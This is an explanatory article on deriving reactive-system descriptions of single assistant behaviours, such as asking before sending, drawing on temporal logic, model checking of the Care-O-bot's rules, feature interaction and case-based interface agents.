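# Extracting reactive-system descriptions of single behaviours from neural-network and case-based assistants

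## What it means to describe one behaviour as a reactive system

A reactive system is a computer system that continually interacts with its surroundings, so a description of it has to cover how it responds over time rather than a single final result. A compiler translates a program and stops, so anyone can judge it by the translation alone. An operating system has no such final output, and neither does an assistant that handles someone's messages. Formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to specify and check systems, describe reactive systems by states, inputs, outputs and transitions between states.

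Engineers who design a reactive system write its description before they build it. Nobody wrote one for an assistant built as a neural network, or for one that acts by recalling similar past cases, so a researcher has to derive it from the finished system. This is called extraction. The hope is that it could describe a single behaviour, such as asking before sending a message, so that people could check, compare and approve that behaviour on its own.

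### Two meanings of "reactive"

Harel and Pnueli (1985), in *On the Development of Reactive Systems*, gave the name "reactive" to a broad class of systems whose behaviour engineers found particularly hard to describe. Harel had met this difficulty while advising the team at Israel Aircraft Industries that was designing the electronics of a fighter aircraft. The team knew in detail the algorithm for measuring the distance to a target, but had trouble describing how the system behaved. In *Statecharts in the Making*, Harel (2009) recalls asking what happens when someone presses a certain button. The engineers would open one volume of the specification at page 389, but if a missile was locked on a ground target, a different clause applied, on page 895 of another volume. By the fifth or sixth question they had to call the Air Force, and by the eighth or ninth the Air Force had no answer either.

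Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, define a reactive system as one whose main role is to maintain an ongoing interaction with its environment rather than to produce a final result when it terminates. Their examples include operating systems and programs that control industrial plants. Harel, Lachover and colleagues (1990), in *STATEMATE*, add interactive software, and a message-handling assistant belongs in that category.

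This definition allows a reactive system to have memory. Research on robots and software agents uses "reactive" more narrowly. Wooldridge, in *Intelligent Agents*, calls an agent "purely reactive" if it decides from the present alone, and gives the thermostat as an example. Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2020), in *A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations*, call a control architecture reactive if its decisions depend only on the current state of the environment. Under their proposed test, an observer who knows the design should be able to predict the response to any stimulus without knowing which stimuli came before. State machines usually fail this test because their response also depends on an internal state that the observer cannot see.

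Biggar and colleagues add that whether a system counts as reactive in the narrower, memoryless sense depends on what one counts as input. A language model that receives the whole conversation at every turn has no memory beyond that transcript, but if only the latest message counts as input, the earlier messages serve as memory. Asking before sending is a pattern in how the assistant treats successive messages, and a "yes" has meaning only while a question is open. The behaviour is therefore reactive in Harel and Pnueli's sense but not in the narrower one.

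### The assistant that asks before it sends

A state machine is a finite set of states with rules that give, for each state and input, the next state and the output. The standard form for present purposes is the Mealy machine, which has six ingredients:

- a finite set of states Q, and a starting state q₀ in it;
- a finite set of input symbols Σ and a finite set of output symbols Λ;
- a transition function δ: Q × Σ → Q, which gives the next state;
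- an output function λ: Q × Σ → Λ, which gives the output.

The input and output symbols together make up the alphabet. Real messages and actions come in endless variety, and somebody has to sort them into this finite list before there can be a machine at all. A trace is the recorded sequence of inputs and outputs of one run. A behaviour is one recognisable pattern of response, as opposed to everything the assistant does. (Manna and Pnueli use "behaviors" for the sequences themselves, so their word corresponds to "trace" here.)

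One example is an assistant that asks before it sends. It has two states, idle and waiting, and starts in idle. Its inputs are request, yes and no. Each cell of the table gives the output and then the next state.

| State | request | yes | no |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | ask → waiting | nothing → idle | nothing → idle |
| waiting | nothing → waiting | send → idle | drop → idle |

Suppose the user enters request, request, yes, yes. The assistant asks, does nothing, sends, and does nothing. The two yeses get different responses because the machine is in the waiting state when the first arrives and in the idle state when the second does. Distinguishing these states takes one bit of memory, which the purely reactive agent lacks.

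Biggar and colleagues use another form, the Moore machine, which attaches outputs to states instead of transitions. In that form the assistant would need five states for the same behaviour, because asking, sending and dropping each need their own state in addition to the two silent ones. When two research groups report machines of different sizes for similar systems, part of the difference may come only from this choice of notation.

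The cell for a second request covers the case where a user asks for a message to Anna and then for one to Ben. If the user then answers "yes", the machine sends a message, but its alphabet has no way to record which message the user confirmed. A designer could add symbols such as request-Anna and request-Ben, but the machine would then need more states. Without such symbols, the table cannot show whether the machine sent the right message.

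### Stating a requirement and checking it

The requirement for this assistant is: never send without a yes since the last ask. Temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "since" to ordinary logic, makes it exact. Philosophers developed temporal logic in the late 1950s to reason about time in natural language, and Pnueli brought it into the verification of programs in 1977, according to the National Academies' *Memorial Tributes* (2012). In symbols the requirement is

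□(send → (¬ask S yes)),

where □ means "at every step", ¬ means "not" and S means "since". At every step where the assistant sends, a yes must have arrived at that step or earlier, with no ask after it.

Manna and Pnueli treat a requirement as a set of permitted runs, and a program satisfies it if every run the program can produce is in the set. A requirement that some bad thing never happens is called a safety property. One convenient way to prove a safety property is to show that it holds at the start and that each step preserves it. It then holds at every point of every run, however long.

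Only one of the table's six cells contains "send", the cell for a yes in the waiting state. In that step a yes has just arrived and no ask has followed it, so the table meets the requirement.

One might also want every yes that triggers a send to answer a question. For that, the checker needs an auxiliary claim that whenever the machine is in waiting, the assistant has asked and has neither sent nor dropped anything since. The machine starts in idle, where the claim holds trivially. A request in idle produces an ask and moves the machine to waiting, which makes the claim true. A second request in waiting produces no output, so the claim stays true. The other four cells all end in idle. Checking six cells therefore proves the property for infinitely many traces, which is the main reason for wanting a state machine.

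The requirement is weaker than it looks, because an assistant that never sends anything satisfies it. Manna and Pnueli give the classic example of this mistake. Their specification requires that two processes never use a shared resource at once, and a program can meet it by never letting either process use the resource. The specification also needs a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. Here, that property could be that every ask eventually leads to a send or a drop. The machine can meet it only if the user eventually answers, so the property also needs the assumption that the user will.

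A less obvious gap is that the requirement allows an assistant to ask once, get a yes and then send ten messages without asking again, because at each send there is still a yes since the last ask. The machine in the table never does this, but another assistant could. A stricter requirement would let each yes cover only one send. Manna and Pnueli call this kind of fault underspecification, and they offer only a partial remedy, a checklist of the types of property a specifier should consider.

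Safety and liveness also differ in what can be established from a log. A single recorded send without a yes refutes the safety requirement, whatever happens later. A log with no violations, however long, doesn't prove anything about runs that weren't recorded. A finite log alone can't refute the liveness requirement that a send or drop eventually happens, because either might still come.

### What people want the description for

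The most direct use is verification. Manna and Pnueli point out that engineers who specify a system as a list of properties can add, drop or change one without touching the rest, and can verify each separately. This is useful for an assistant whose other abilities nobody can specify, because the rule about sending can be precise even if "write a tactful reply" never will be.

The same description can serve as a guard. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) develops "shields", which intervene in a system's decisions to keep them within a requirement, and uses them to prevent simulated cars from colliding with other road users. A shield around the assistant could block any send without a fresh yes, and its builder would not need to know how the assistant works inside. If the only aim is to prevent a particular action, a shield is a serious alternative to extraction. However, it must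 recognise requests, answers and sends correctly, and it does not show what the assistant would have done without it.

In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) define certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with the regulations. At the time, they saw no way to turn written standards into formal specifications that checking tools could use, and they found that most standards contained little about autonomy. A state machine for one behaviour would give an examiner something definite to compare with a rule. But Fisher and colleagues argue that an examiner must sometimes know why a system acted as well as what it did. For example, a car may speed because it has the wrong speed limit or because its software has selected speeding as the way to avoid an accident, and the speedometer reading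 would be the same in both cases.

People also want to predict what the assistant will do, which is easier with a small machine than with a long text. Harel tells of an Air Force pilot who walked into a meeting and saw a complicated state diagram on the blackboard. He had never seen one before. An engineer explained that the rounded rectangles were states and the arrows were transitions, and after a couple of minutes the pilot correctly pointed out an arrow that went to the wrong place. This is one anecdote, told by the inventor of the notation, and the pilot knew the aircraft well, but he probably could not have found the same error in a file of network weights.

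Lastly, rules that are each sensible can conflict when an assistant follows them together, such as asking before sending, staying quiet at night and forwarding urgent messages at once. Telephone engineers named this problem feature interaction. If each behaviour has its own machine, a checker can combine the machines and search for conflicts. However, the combined machine can be large. Ten behaviours with two states each give up to 1,024 combined states, which is one reason Harel advises against a single chart for an entire system.

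### Why there is no part to point to

If a program has a rule for asking, an engineer can open the file and read it, but a neural network has no such written rule. The network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by stored weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function. Training starts with roughly random weights and repeatedly adjusts them all in the direction that improves the outputs on the training examples. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next fragment.

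Developers train a monolithic network as a whole and set no weights aside for asking before sending. The weights that help produce the question also help translate a menu. Training may still have produced a compact mechanism for the behaviour. Researchers can investigate whether it did through mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal values and weights to learn which computation produces its outputs.

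A case-based reasoner is easier to read than a neural network, but its behaviours are hardly easier to describe as reactive systems. It stores past situations together with what someone did in them, and it handles a new situation by retrieving similar cases and adapting their solutions. Such an assistant might ask before writing to a client because in the nearest stored cases the user wanted to be asked. Anyone can read those cases, but the behaviour comes from the collection of cases, the measure of similarity and the method of adaptation together. If one case is added in which the user told the assistant to go ahead without asking, the assistant may stop asking for many similar messages, although nobody has edited a rule. If the assistant stores each new episode as it works, an extracted machine may no longer match its behaviour a month later.

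### Four tests for an extracted machine

It is easy to draw a diagram with two states and some transitions and call it a description of an assistant. Four questions help to judge how good a description it is.

A system may come with its own alphabet, or the researcher may invent one. A thermostat comes with its alphabet, since its sensor has two signals, too cold and OK. Wooldridge models perception as a function from states of the environment to percepts, so an agent cannot distinguish two states that produce the same percept. For example, his thermostat receives the same percept whether or not John Major is Prime Minister, and it does not need to distinguish the two cases.

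With a message assistant, the researcher has to supply a similar function, which is much harder to get right. It has to classify "Sure", "fine, but not to Ben" and two days of silence as yes, no or something else. If it gives the same symbol to two messages that the assistant treats differently, the same sequence of symbols will lead to different outputs and no deterministic machine will fit. A worse error is to record a "yes" inside a forwarded email as the user's own, because the extracted machine may then satisfy the requirement while the real assistant sends a message on a stranger's approval. A proof about the machine therefore applies to the assistant only if the function classifies the assistant's inputs correctly.

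A faithful description agrees with the system on a stated set of situations and, where its author also claims this, for the same internal reasons. The set must be stated because two agents that match in one environment may differ in another. Wooldridge calls two agents behaviourally equivalent with respect to an environment if they have the same possible histories in it. Language models commonly choose their words at random from the probabilities they compute, so their behaviour can vary between identical trials. An assistant that asks in 98 of 100 such trials matches the table only approximately, and a claim of faithfulness must include that rate.

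The claim that two assistants follow the table for the same reasons is stronger than the claim that both follow it. One assistant may ask before sending because a sent message cannot be called back, and another because the word "send" appeared in the request. Both follow the table on ordinary requests, but only the first asks when the user writes "forward this to Anna".

A machine can cover one behaviour or the whole system. Harel judged that one big machine for the aircraft would be fruitless, partly because the number of states grows exponentially and partly because a bare list of states and transitions has no structure to guide a reader. Similarly, a machine for the whole assistant may be correct but useless to someone who wants to approve the rule about sending. A machine for one behaviour may leave out some of the ways that behaviour can occur. For example, if the assistant asks before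 sending every email but its calendar function mails out invitations without asking, a machine extracted from the email conversations alone will pass a check that the whole assistant would fail.

In black-box extraction, the researcher can check faithfulness only by comparing inputs and outputs. The example has three input symbols, so there are 59,049 input sequences of length ten, and a computer can try them all, at least with one fixed wording per symbol. But an assistant that follows the table for fifty requests and sends unasked on the fifty-first would pass every one of those trials. Tests can establish agreement on all sequences only if the tester has a bound on how many states the real system has, and nobody has a useful bound for a large network. The L* algorithm, which builds an automaton by querying a system, has the same problem when it must check that the automaton is correct.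 White-box extraction also uses the system's internal values, which might in principle show that the system does not count requests up to fifty, but only if the researcher can interpret those values correctly.

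## Assistants whose behaviours were written as separate rules

When designers write an assistant's behaviours as rules, researchers don't have to guess how many states it has. One such assistant is the Care-O-bot, a mobile home robot with an arm, a tray and a synthetic voice. The Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation developed it, and the University of Hertfordshire runs one in a suburban house full of sensors. In *The fridge door is open*, Dixon, Webster and colleagues translated the robot's rules into a model that a program could check exhaustively. Because the reactive description comes with the design, this case is a standard of comparison for descriptions that researchers have to extract.

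### From rules to a model

The robot's database holds 31 default behaviours. Each has a list of preconditions, a list of actions, a priority between 0 and 90, and a flag for whether other behaviours may interrupt it. The preconditions of the fridge alert, for example, are that the fridge door has been open for more than 30 seconds and that the robot has not yet alerted the user. If both hold, the robot turns its light yellow, drives to the living room, turns the light white and says that the fridge door is open. It then cancels three stored goals, offers the user some options on its screen and records that it has given the alert.

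The robot runs one behaviour at a time. When the preconditions of several behaviours hold, it runs the one with the highest priority. Answering the doorbell has priority 70, the fridge alert 60 and going to the kitchen 40. The fridge alert runs to the end once it has started, but the trip to the kitchen stops as soon as the preconditions of a higher-priority behaviour hold.

A model checker is a program that takes a finite model of a system and a requirement in temporal logic, and searches all runs of the model for a violation. If there is one, the checker can return the offending run. Dixon and colleagues used a model checker called NuSMV and wrote its input by hand, as follows:

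1. Each yes-or-no fact in the rules became a variable that is either true or false.
2. Each kind of robot action became a variable with a short list of values. The robot's location, for instance, can be the living room, TV, sofa, table, kitchen or charging point.
3. Further variables record which behaviour the robot has selected, which one it is executing and which step it has reached.
4. To select the next behaviour, the model goes down a list with the highest priorities at the top and takes the first behaviour whose preconditions hold.
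5. Sensor readings, such as those for the fridge, the television and the doorbell, can change to any value at any step, so the checker covers every order of events in the house.
6. Most short waits disappear. One behaviour requires a goal to have been false for an hour, and the model counts that hour in quarters.

A state of the model is one combination of values for all these variables, and the model can reach 130,593 states. A diagram of them would be too large for anyone to read, but people can read the 31 behaviours and let the computer work out the combinations.

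Translating rules by hand is slow and error-prone, and the set of behaviours kept changing, so Gainer automated the translation in *Verification for a Robotic Assistant*. The program parses each rule into an intermediate form that lists the variables, preconditions and actions, then generates the NuSMV input from it. It also keeps more of the timing. For the fridge's 30-second condition, it adds a counter that rises at each step while the door is open and returns to zero when the door closes. The user chooses how many seconds a step represents, because shorter steps produce more states. Gainer, Dixon and colleagues (2017) later described the tool in *CRutoN*.

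Automation was difficult because the rules had no defined syntax and nobody had written down what they meant. Gainer worked out the syntax and meaning from the database and from correspondence with Hertfordshire. Some names were misspelled, so the program has to infer whether two similar names refer to the same variable, or ask the user. Gainer also had to rewrite the first parser after overlooking two database fields. One determines whether "and" or "or" joins a precondition to the next, and the other negates a precondition. A model of the rules can therefore be unfaithful even when the designers have written every rule down.

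### What the checker found

Dixon and colleagues tested seven properties. Each took between 6 and 13 seconds on an ordinary computer.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the fridge is open and the robot has not alerted the user, it will eventually go to the living room and then say that the fridge is open. | False |
| The same, if the robot has also selected the fridge alert. | True |
| If the user selects "go to kitchen", the robot will eventually be in the kitchen. | False |
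| The same, if the robot also selects the kitchen behaviour at some point. | False |
| If someone is on the sofa, the TV is on and the goal of watching TV has been false for an hour, the robot will eventually be at the sofa and suggest watching TV. | False |
| If the robot starts to raise its tray, the tray will eventually be up, and later the robot's internal flag will record this. | True |
| If the preconditions of the fridge alert hold during the trip to the kitchen, and the tray is not moving, the trip stops at the next step. | True |

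Dixon and colleagues expected all seven results, and the four false ones are not faults in the robot. The doorbell can take priority over the fridge alert, and an interruption can stop the robot partway to the kitchen. But someone who read only the fridge rule would probably have expected the first property to hold. The rule describes the fridge behaviour correctly, but the reader also needs to know the other behaviours to tell whether the robot will carry it out.

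Some violations are harmless. For example, if the user shuts the fridge while the robot is dealing with the doorbell, the robot never gives the fridge alert, but the alert is no longer needed. A more useful test would add assumptions about the house, such as that the fridge door stays open and the bell eventually stops ringing.

An earlier approach shows how much the environment matters. In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues modelled the robot and its surroundings in Brahms, a language for simulating people and machines that work together. In the first version of that work, a simulated person did one of six things at a time and the doorbell never rang, so only one behaviour could start at once. The model also left out priorities and interruptions. It had at least 652,573 states, about five times as many as Dixon and colleagues'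 later model, although it covered fewer combinations of events. Dixon and colleagues could not prove any of its verified properties in the later model. The property "the robot will reach the kitchen" held for the same robot only when the house was quiet.

The proofs also assume that commands succeed. In the model, the step for driving to the living room sets the location to "living room", so the second property would hold even if a chair blocked the real robot's path. Dixon and colleagues modelled the robot at this level because they think verification of such robots should address decisions, not low-level movement.

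A smaller mismatch is that the model and the robot handle ties differently. Eight behaviours share priority 40. The robot loads behaviours of equal priority in random order, but the model's list has a fixed order, so the model may omit some runs that the robot can produce. None of the three true properties seems to depend on this, but a property about two of those eight behaviours might. Gainer's program has an option that makes the choice random.

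### Rules that are correct and still conflict

The telephone engineers who named feature interaction met the same difficulty when they added features to exchanges. Call waiting plays a tone when a second call arrives on a busy line, so that the subscriber can switch to it. Call forwarding sends a call that arrives on a busy line to another number. Both work well separately. If a subscriber has both, one specification requires

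□(second call → tone)

and the other requires

□(second call → forward).

One call can't go to two places, so the system must break one of these requirements. A checker that examined each feature alone would pass both. The exchange can give one feature priority, as the Care-O-bot does with its behaviours, but then the other feature's requirement fails in some situations, as the fridge property did.

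*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) adds to this standard example cases in which the conflict is harder to see. A smart home may have separate controllers for the heating, a ceiling fan and the windows. The fan can blow heated air out of an open window even though the controllers exchange no messages. A checker that combined the three programs would miss this conflict unless its model also included the movement of air.

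Conflicts become more likely when users can add behaviours of their own. Koay, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference*, studied a system that lets people without technical training teach the Care-O-bot. The user chooses what the robot should do and when, and the system turns this into a rule. A checker then compares the new rule with the existing ones. Let P(b) be the set of preconditions of behaviour b, all of which must hold, and π(b) its priority. Then

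- b₁ overrides b₂ if P(b₁) ⊆ P(b₂) and π(b₁) > π(b₂), in which case b₂ never runs;
- b₁ interferes with b₂ if P(b₁) ⊆ P(b₂) and π(b₁) = π(b₂), in which case b₂ might never run.

Suppose the robot already goes to the kitchen whenever the fridge is open, with priority 30. A user adds a rule with priority 10 saying that if the fridge is open and someone is on the sofa, the robot should go to the sofa and say so. The new rule will never run, because whenever its preconditions hold, those of the higher-priority old rule hold too. If the higher-priority rule has the extra preconditions instead, it blocks the other rule only when they hold, and the checker reports a potential override.

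The comparison takes less than a second, but Koay and colleagues chose it over a model checker mainly because they saw no easy way to explain a model checker's output to ordinary users. But it finds fewer conflicts than a model checker would. In one task of their study, the robot had to go to the kitchen when the kettle was on, and in another, to the sofa when someone sat there. If someone sits on the sofa while the kettle is on, both rules' preconditions hold and the rules have equal priority. Neither set of preconditions contains the other, so by the definitions the comparison gives no warning.

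The study had 20 participants aged 26 to 69. They played technicians setting up the robot for a fictional older woman called Ethel, and two of their tasks created conflicts that the checker can detect. In one, the kettle was supposed to trigger the robot to go both to the kitchen and to the sofa. Each participant did one part with the checker on and the other with it off. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated how well the system helped them understand how behaviours interfere, and the average was 4.45 with the checker and 3.8 without it. For help with resolving inconsistencies in their instructions, the averages were 4.0 and 3.3. General usability was nearly the same with and without the checker.

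Both differences were statistically significant, but they measure participants' opinions, and Koay and colleagues do not report whether participants resolved more conflicts with the checker on. They found no significant effect of programming experience, but only eight of the 20 participants had programmed robots, so the study could have missed a small or moderate effect.

### When the parts are learned

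The conflicts so far involve parts that someone specified. Kästner and colleagues argue that the problem is worse in systems built from several machine-learning models, because no specification determines whether each model's output is right or wrong. If a tax program prints the wrong amount, an engineer can check the income, the deductions and the report in turn to find the faulty part, and correcting that part never makes the program less correct. A learned model usually has only an accuracy rate, and they note that accuracy rates do not combine in a simple way.

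Kästner and colleagues' main example is a photo-captioning system that Nushi and colleagues had studied earlier. One model detects objects, a second writes 500 candidate sentences about them, and a third picks the best sentence. The system's caption for one photograph mentioned a teddy bear on top of a computer, although there was no computer. When Nushi and colleagues corrected the detector's output by hand, the caption got worse and described a person wearing glasses and holding the bear. Kästner and colleagues suggest that the corrected list of objects gave more weight to the glasses, and that the second model treated a person in glasses as more plausible than a teddy bear in glasses.

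They do not think this makes learned components unique, since most ordinary software also has vague or incomplete specifications and engineers manage anyway. Even a thin specification can be useful. *Explainable Composition of Aggregated Assistants* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2020) describes an assistant assembled from separate skills, each of which declares its inputs and possible outputs. A loan skill, for example, needs an account number, income, credit score, identification and loan amount. A planning program uses these declarations to put the skills in a workable order. It tracks only whether a value is known, not what the value is, so it can ensure that the loan skill gets a credit score but cannot check whether the resulting decision is sensible.

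Kästner and colleagues write about separate models that pass outputs to one another, and it is less obvious that their argument applies to several behaviours inside one network. Those behaviours certainly also lack specifications and can conflict. If developers train a network both to ask before sending and to forward urgent messages immediately, it has to do something when an urgent message arrives, but nobody has written down which behaviour takes priority. One can look this up in the Care-O-bot's priority table, but for the network one has to test situations in which both behaviours apply. Thirty-one behaviours form 465 pairs, and the result for a pair could change with the wording of a message.

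The remedies carry over less well to a single network. Kästner and colleagues recommend isolating components, controlling the channels between them and deciding in advance how to settle conflicts. For example, a car's cruise control, emergency braking and map may each output a target speed, and the car can take the lowest. That rule needs separate outputs to compare, but a monolithic network delivers only one, after any competition between its behaviours has been resolved internally. Nushi and colleagues could correct the object detector because its output was a readable list. In a single network, a researcher would first have to find internal values that play the same role, and these might not exist.

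A network may still settle conflicts well. The caption system's third model learned from data how to combine the outputs of the other two, and a network trained on many examples of urgent messages might make better choices than a fixed priority order would. But an examiner has no written rule to compare those choices with.

### A pilot's assistant built in two ways

In *Designing The Interaction For Pilot Decision Assistance*, Khait, Ardila-Torres and colleagues at Airbus describe a cockpit assistant that helps pilots with tasks such as diverting to another airport. They set out to build it in both ways, and they compare two versions of its dialogue manager, the component that chooses the assistant's next action.

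In the state-machine version, each skill has its own machine, and a state may contain a smaller machine. The machines run in parallel, and the assistant's state is the combination of their states. A message from the pilot moves every machine that is waiting for that type of message. This is convenient, but if two skills are waiting for a "yes", one "yes" could answer both questions. The designers would still have to notice this feature interaction, but they or a checker can search the states and transitions for it.

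In the learned version, the engineers write "stories", example dialogues between a pilot and the assistant, and train a network on them. If a conversation matches a story exactly, the assistant does what the story prescribes. Otherwise a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, extrapolates from the stories. Advocates say this method takes less effort and handles unexpected situations better.

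The learned version keeps the fixed alphabet. Both versions use a trained language component to sort the pilot's words into a fixed list of intentions, and the network chooses from a fixed list of actions. A description is therefore much easier to extract from the learned manager than from an assistant that reads and writes free text. As with the message assistant, though, any proof about the state machines depends on the language component classifying the words correctly.

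The learned version has no transition diagram. Nobody can look up in advance what the assistant will do in a conversation that matches no story, and no separate part shows which skill is waiting for what. To change one response, an engineer has to add or edit stories and retrain, which may change other responses as well, whereas in a state machine the engineer can redraw an arrow. This is a serious drawback in a cockpit. Airbus's requirements include verification methods beyond pilot trials, compliance with the authorities' guidance on learning and explainability, and the ability to reproduce, understand and correct in-service faults.

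The comparison was still under way when Khait and colleagues described it, so they have no measured results to test the claims made for either method. They also consider a hybrid in which state machines generate the stories used to train the network. The state machines would remain as a written standard for testing the network, but the network could still behave differently from them in conversations that the stories do not cover.

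### Replacing part of a network with rules

In *Labor Division with Movable Walls*, Harel, Marron and colleagues (2019) propose moving a learned component's work into explicit rules piece by piece. Suppose a network handles all of a home robot's obstacle avoidance. Engineers would first write rules for well-understood obstacles such as walls, fences and standard no-entry signs, and leave only the unusual ones to a network. Later they might reduce the network's job to recognising a wet-floor sign or a strip of tape, while a rule works out which area the robot must avoid.

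Scenario-based programming combines rules that were written separately. Each rule is a small program, called a scenario, that runs alongside the others without calling them. At each step, a scenario can request events, wait for events or block them. An event-selection mechanism then chooses an event that some scenario requests and none blocks, and wakes the scenarios affected by it. For example, a scenario could block "send" until "yes" occurs. A neural network can take part by reporting events, such as a traffic light turning green, or by requesting and blocking events.

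This adds a visible point, missing from the monolithic version, where the network's proposal is combined with those of other components. Features can still interact. If one scenario requests an event that another always blocks, the event never happens, and someone still has to look for such conflicts. But because each scenario is explicit, a checker can search their combinations, much as NuSMV searched the robot's rules.

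Harel and colleagues present this as an idea for research and have not tested a system built this way. They concede that splitting a learned component may not produce smaller or simpler parts. It is also unclear how engineers would know they had removed exactly the intended piece of behaviour from a network. One suggestion is to use tools that infer scenarios from logs of the network's inputs and actions. This is a form of black-box extraction, except that engineers would then run the extracted rule in place of part of the network. A mistake in the rule would therefore affect the robot's actions as well as the accuracy of the description.

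## A personal assistant that acts by recalling similar cases

Harel and colleagues suggested inferring explicit rules from logs of what a network does. In the early 1990s, Pattie Maes and Robyn Kozierok, at the MIT Media Lab, built assistants that used logs of a person's actions without inferring any rules. Each assistant stored what its user did in each situation. When a new situation arose, it looked up the most similar stored ones and proposed the action the user had taken in them.

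### How Maes's agents chose an action

*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes a mail clerk and a calendar manager built on the same design. Other designers at the time either had users write rules for their own assistants, which took too much effort and insight, or had engineers supply a large body of knowledge about the application and its users, which was expensive and left the assistant unable to adapt. Maes and Kozierok thought learning would work better if a user's work was repetitive and different users repeated different things. The second condition matters because an engineer could write the rules once if everyone had the same habits.

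The mail clerk describes a message by features that its programmers chose, such as the sender, the recipients, keywords in the subject line and whether the user has replied. The calendar agent has 32 features, according to Kozierok and Maes (1992), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*. They cover the proposed meeting, any conflicting meetings and the user's day and week. Both agents work in the same way:

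1. Each time the user acts, the agent stores the situation and the action as a pair.
2. In a new situation, it computes a distance to every stored situation, which is a weighted sum of the differences in each feature.
3. It takes the nearest few, five in the calendar experiment, and gives each action among them a score based on the distances.
4. It predicts the action with the highest score.

The agent also works out the differences and weights from the stored pairs. Two values of a feature are close if the user has tended to do the same thing with both. Two senders whose messages always go into the same folder are therefore close, even if their names have nothing in common. A feature has a large weight if its value in the new situation has predicted the user's action well in the past.

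Computing the weights is slow, so the agent does it overnight. In the 1992 design, the user's actions had no effect until the next day. In the 1993 version, the agent uses new pairs immediately and updates only the weights overnight. When the memory is full, the agent deletes the oldest pair. Its response to a given message can therefore change after a user action, an overnight weight update or the deletion of an old pair.

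### When the agent asks and when it acts

With each prediction the agent computes a confidence:

confidence = (1 − (d_p / n_p) / (d_o / n_o)) × (n_p + n_o) / N.

Here d_p is the distance to the nearest case with the predicted action, and n_p is the number of such cases among the N nearest that lie within a fixed maximum distance. d_o and n_o are the same measures for cases with other actions. Negative results count as zero. Confidence is high if the cases with the predicted action are close and numerous and the nearest case with a different action is far away.

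The user sets two thresholds for each type of action. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggests the action and the user accepts it or does something else. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, the agent acts without asking and lists the action in a report. Maes and Kozierok expected users to set higher "do-it" thresholds for actions that are hard to reverse.

So this agent asks before acting partly because of an explicit rule. If the user sets the "do-it" threshold for sending above any confidence the agent can reach, the agent will never send without approval, whatever cases it has stored. An examiner can establish this from the program alone, much as with the Care-O-bot's rules. The cases determine the rest, including which messages prompt a suggestion and, with an ordinary threshold, when the agent stops asking.

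The agent also stores each action that the user approves. More nearby cases with the same action generally raise its confidence in that action, so a user who keeps approving will eventually stop getting approval requests. Maes and Kozierok wanted this because it lets the user hand over work gradually as trust develops. But it conflicts with the stricter requirement that each approval cover only one send, because approving one message in March helps to authorise a different message in June.

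### What the tests found

Kozierok and Maes tested seven calendar agents on several months of invented meeting requests. They based the users on a professor, her director and her students, gave each a timetable and preferences, and wrote responses to match. Wrong predictions became much rarer over time. Confidence in correct predictions rose, while confidence in wrong ones stayed low. The confidence result matters more for the thresholds, because an agent with low confidence in its wrong predictions will ask the user instead of acting on them. However, the simulated users had consistent preferences by design, and Kozierok and Maes expected real people's inconsistencies to slow the learning.

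*Collaborative Interface Agents* (Lashkari, Metral and Maes, 1994) describes a test on real mail, about 100 messages from each of two graduate students over three days. With a low "tell-me" threshold of 0.1, a new agent needed about 40 examples before it consistently had suggestions. It made several mistakes early on and several more near the end, when the student began to do something new. When the new agent was allowed to consult the other student's experienced agent, it could make confident, accurate predictions from the start. This makes the assistant harder to describe, because part of its behaviour now depends on cases stored by another agent.

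Maes and Kozierok argued that keeping individual cases might give better predictions than rules, because no information is lost. Payne, Edwards and Green (1997) made a similar comparison in *Experience with Rule Induction and k-Nearest Neighbor Methods for Interface Agents*. Two learning programs sorted 408 messages into 12 mailboxes. CN2, which produced readable if-then rules, got 65 percent right on average. The other program, which compared each message with stored ones, got 57 percent. On a second task, judging whether news articles were interesting or dull, CN2 got 59 percent and the other program 51 percent. The rules took 30 to 40 times longer to compute, and they did not reflect new examples until they were recomputed.

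Some of the difference came from voting. The case-based program classified each message by a vote among the ten nearest stored messages, and it did badly on one small mailbox that CN2 handled well. With ten votes, a class with few stored examples can lose even when its examples are the closest. Similarly, if a user has wanted to be asked only three times, always about letters to a lawyer, the assistant could fail to ask about the next one.

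CN2 turns a log into readable rules. Payne and colleagues trained both CN2 and the case-based program on the user's actions, so the rules describe the user's habits, which the case-based program reproduces in a partly different way. To extract a description of the case-based program itself, one would have to train CN2 on that program's decisions and then measure how often the two agree.

### Retrieve, reuse, revise, retain

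The standard account of this kind of system comes from Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*. They divide the work into a cycle of four steps. Suppose an assistant has a draft to a new client:

- **Retrieve.** The assistant finds the most similar stored case, for example a letter to another client that the user wanted to see before it went out.
- **Reuse.** It applies what was done then, with changes where the situations differ. It asks about the new letter and names the new client.
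- **Revise.** Someone or something tests the solution and repairs it if it fails. The user may reply that there was no need to ask.
- **Retain.** The assistant stores the useful part of the experience, which is then available for the next problem.

Aamodt and Plaza distinguish typical case-based reasoning, in which the system adapts an old solution, from simpler methods that only search a large memory. Maes's agents are closer to the simpler methods, because they choose from a fixed set of actions and largely copy the one in the retrieved cases. If a system adapts old solutions, the description of its behaviour also has to cover the program that adapts them.

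Dignum (2022), in *Social Practices*, illustrates the difficulty with a parent taking children to school. The best stored case may match today's situation in everything except the time, which was 8:50 in the stored case and is 8:30 today. The parent in the stored case drove fast because they were late, but today's parent has no reason to. People make this correction easily, but Dignum notes that an algorithm that does so is hard to find. Because one feature can completely change the right action, the system needs very many cases, and in fields such as crisis management nobody can collect them by trial and error.

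Systems also differ in how they store new cases. PROTOS, one of the systems Aamodt and Plaza discuss, may merge a new case with a very similar old one or not store it at all. Two assistants with the same history could therefore store different cases, and behave differently, if their designers made different choices about what to keep.

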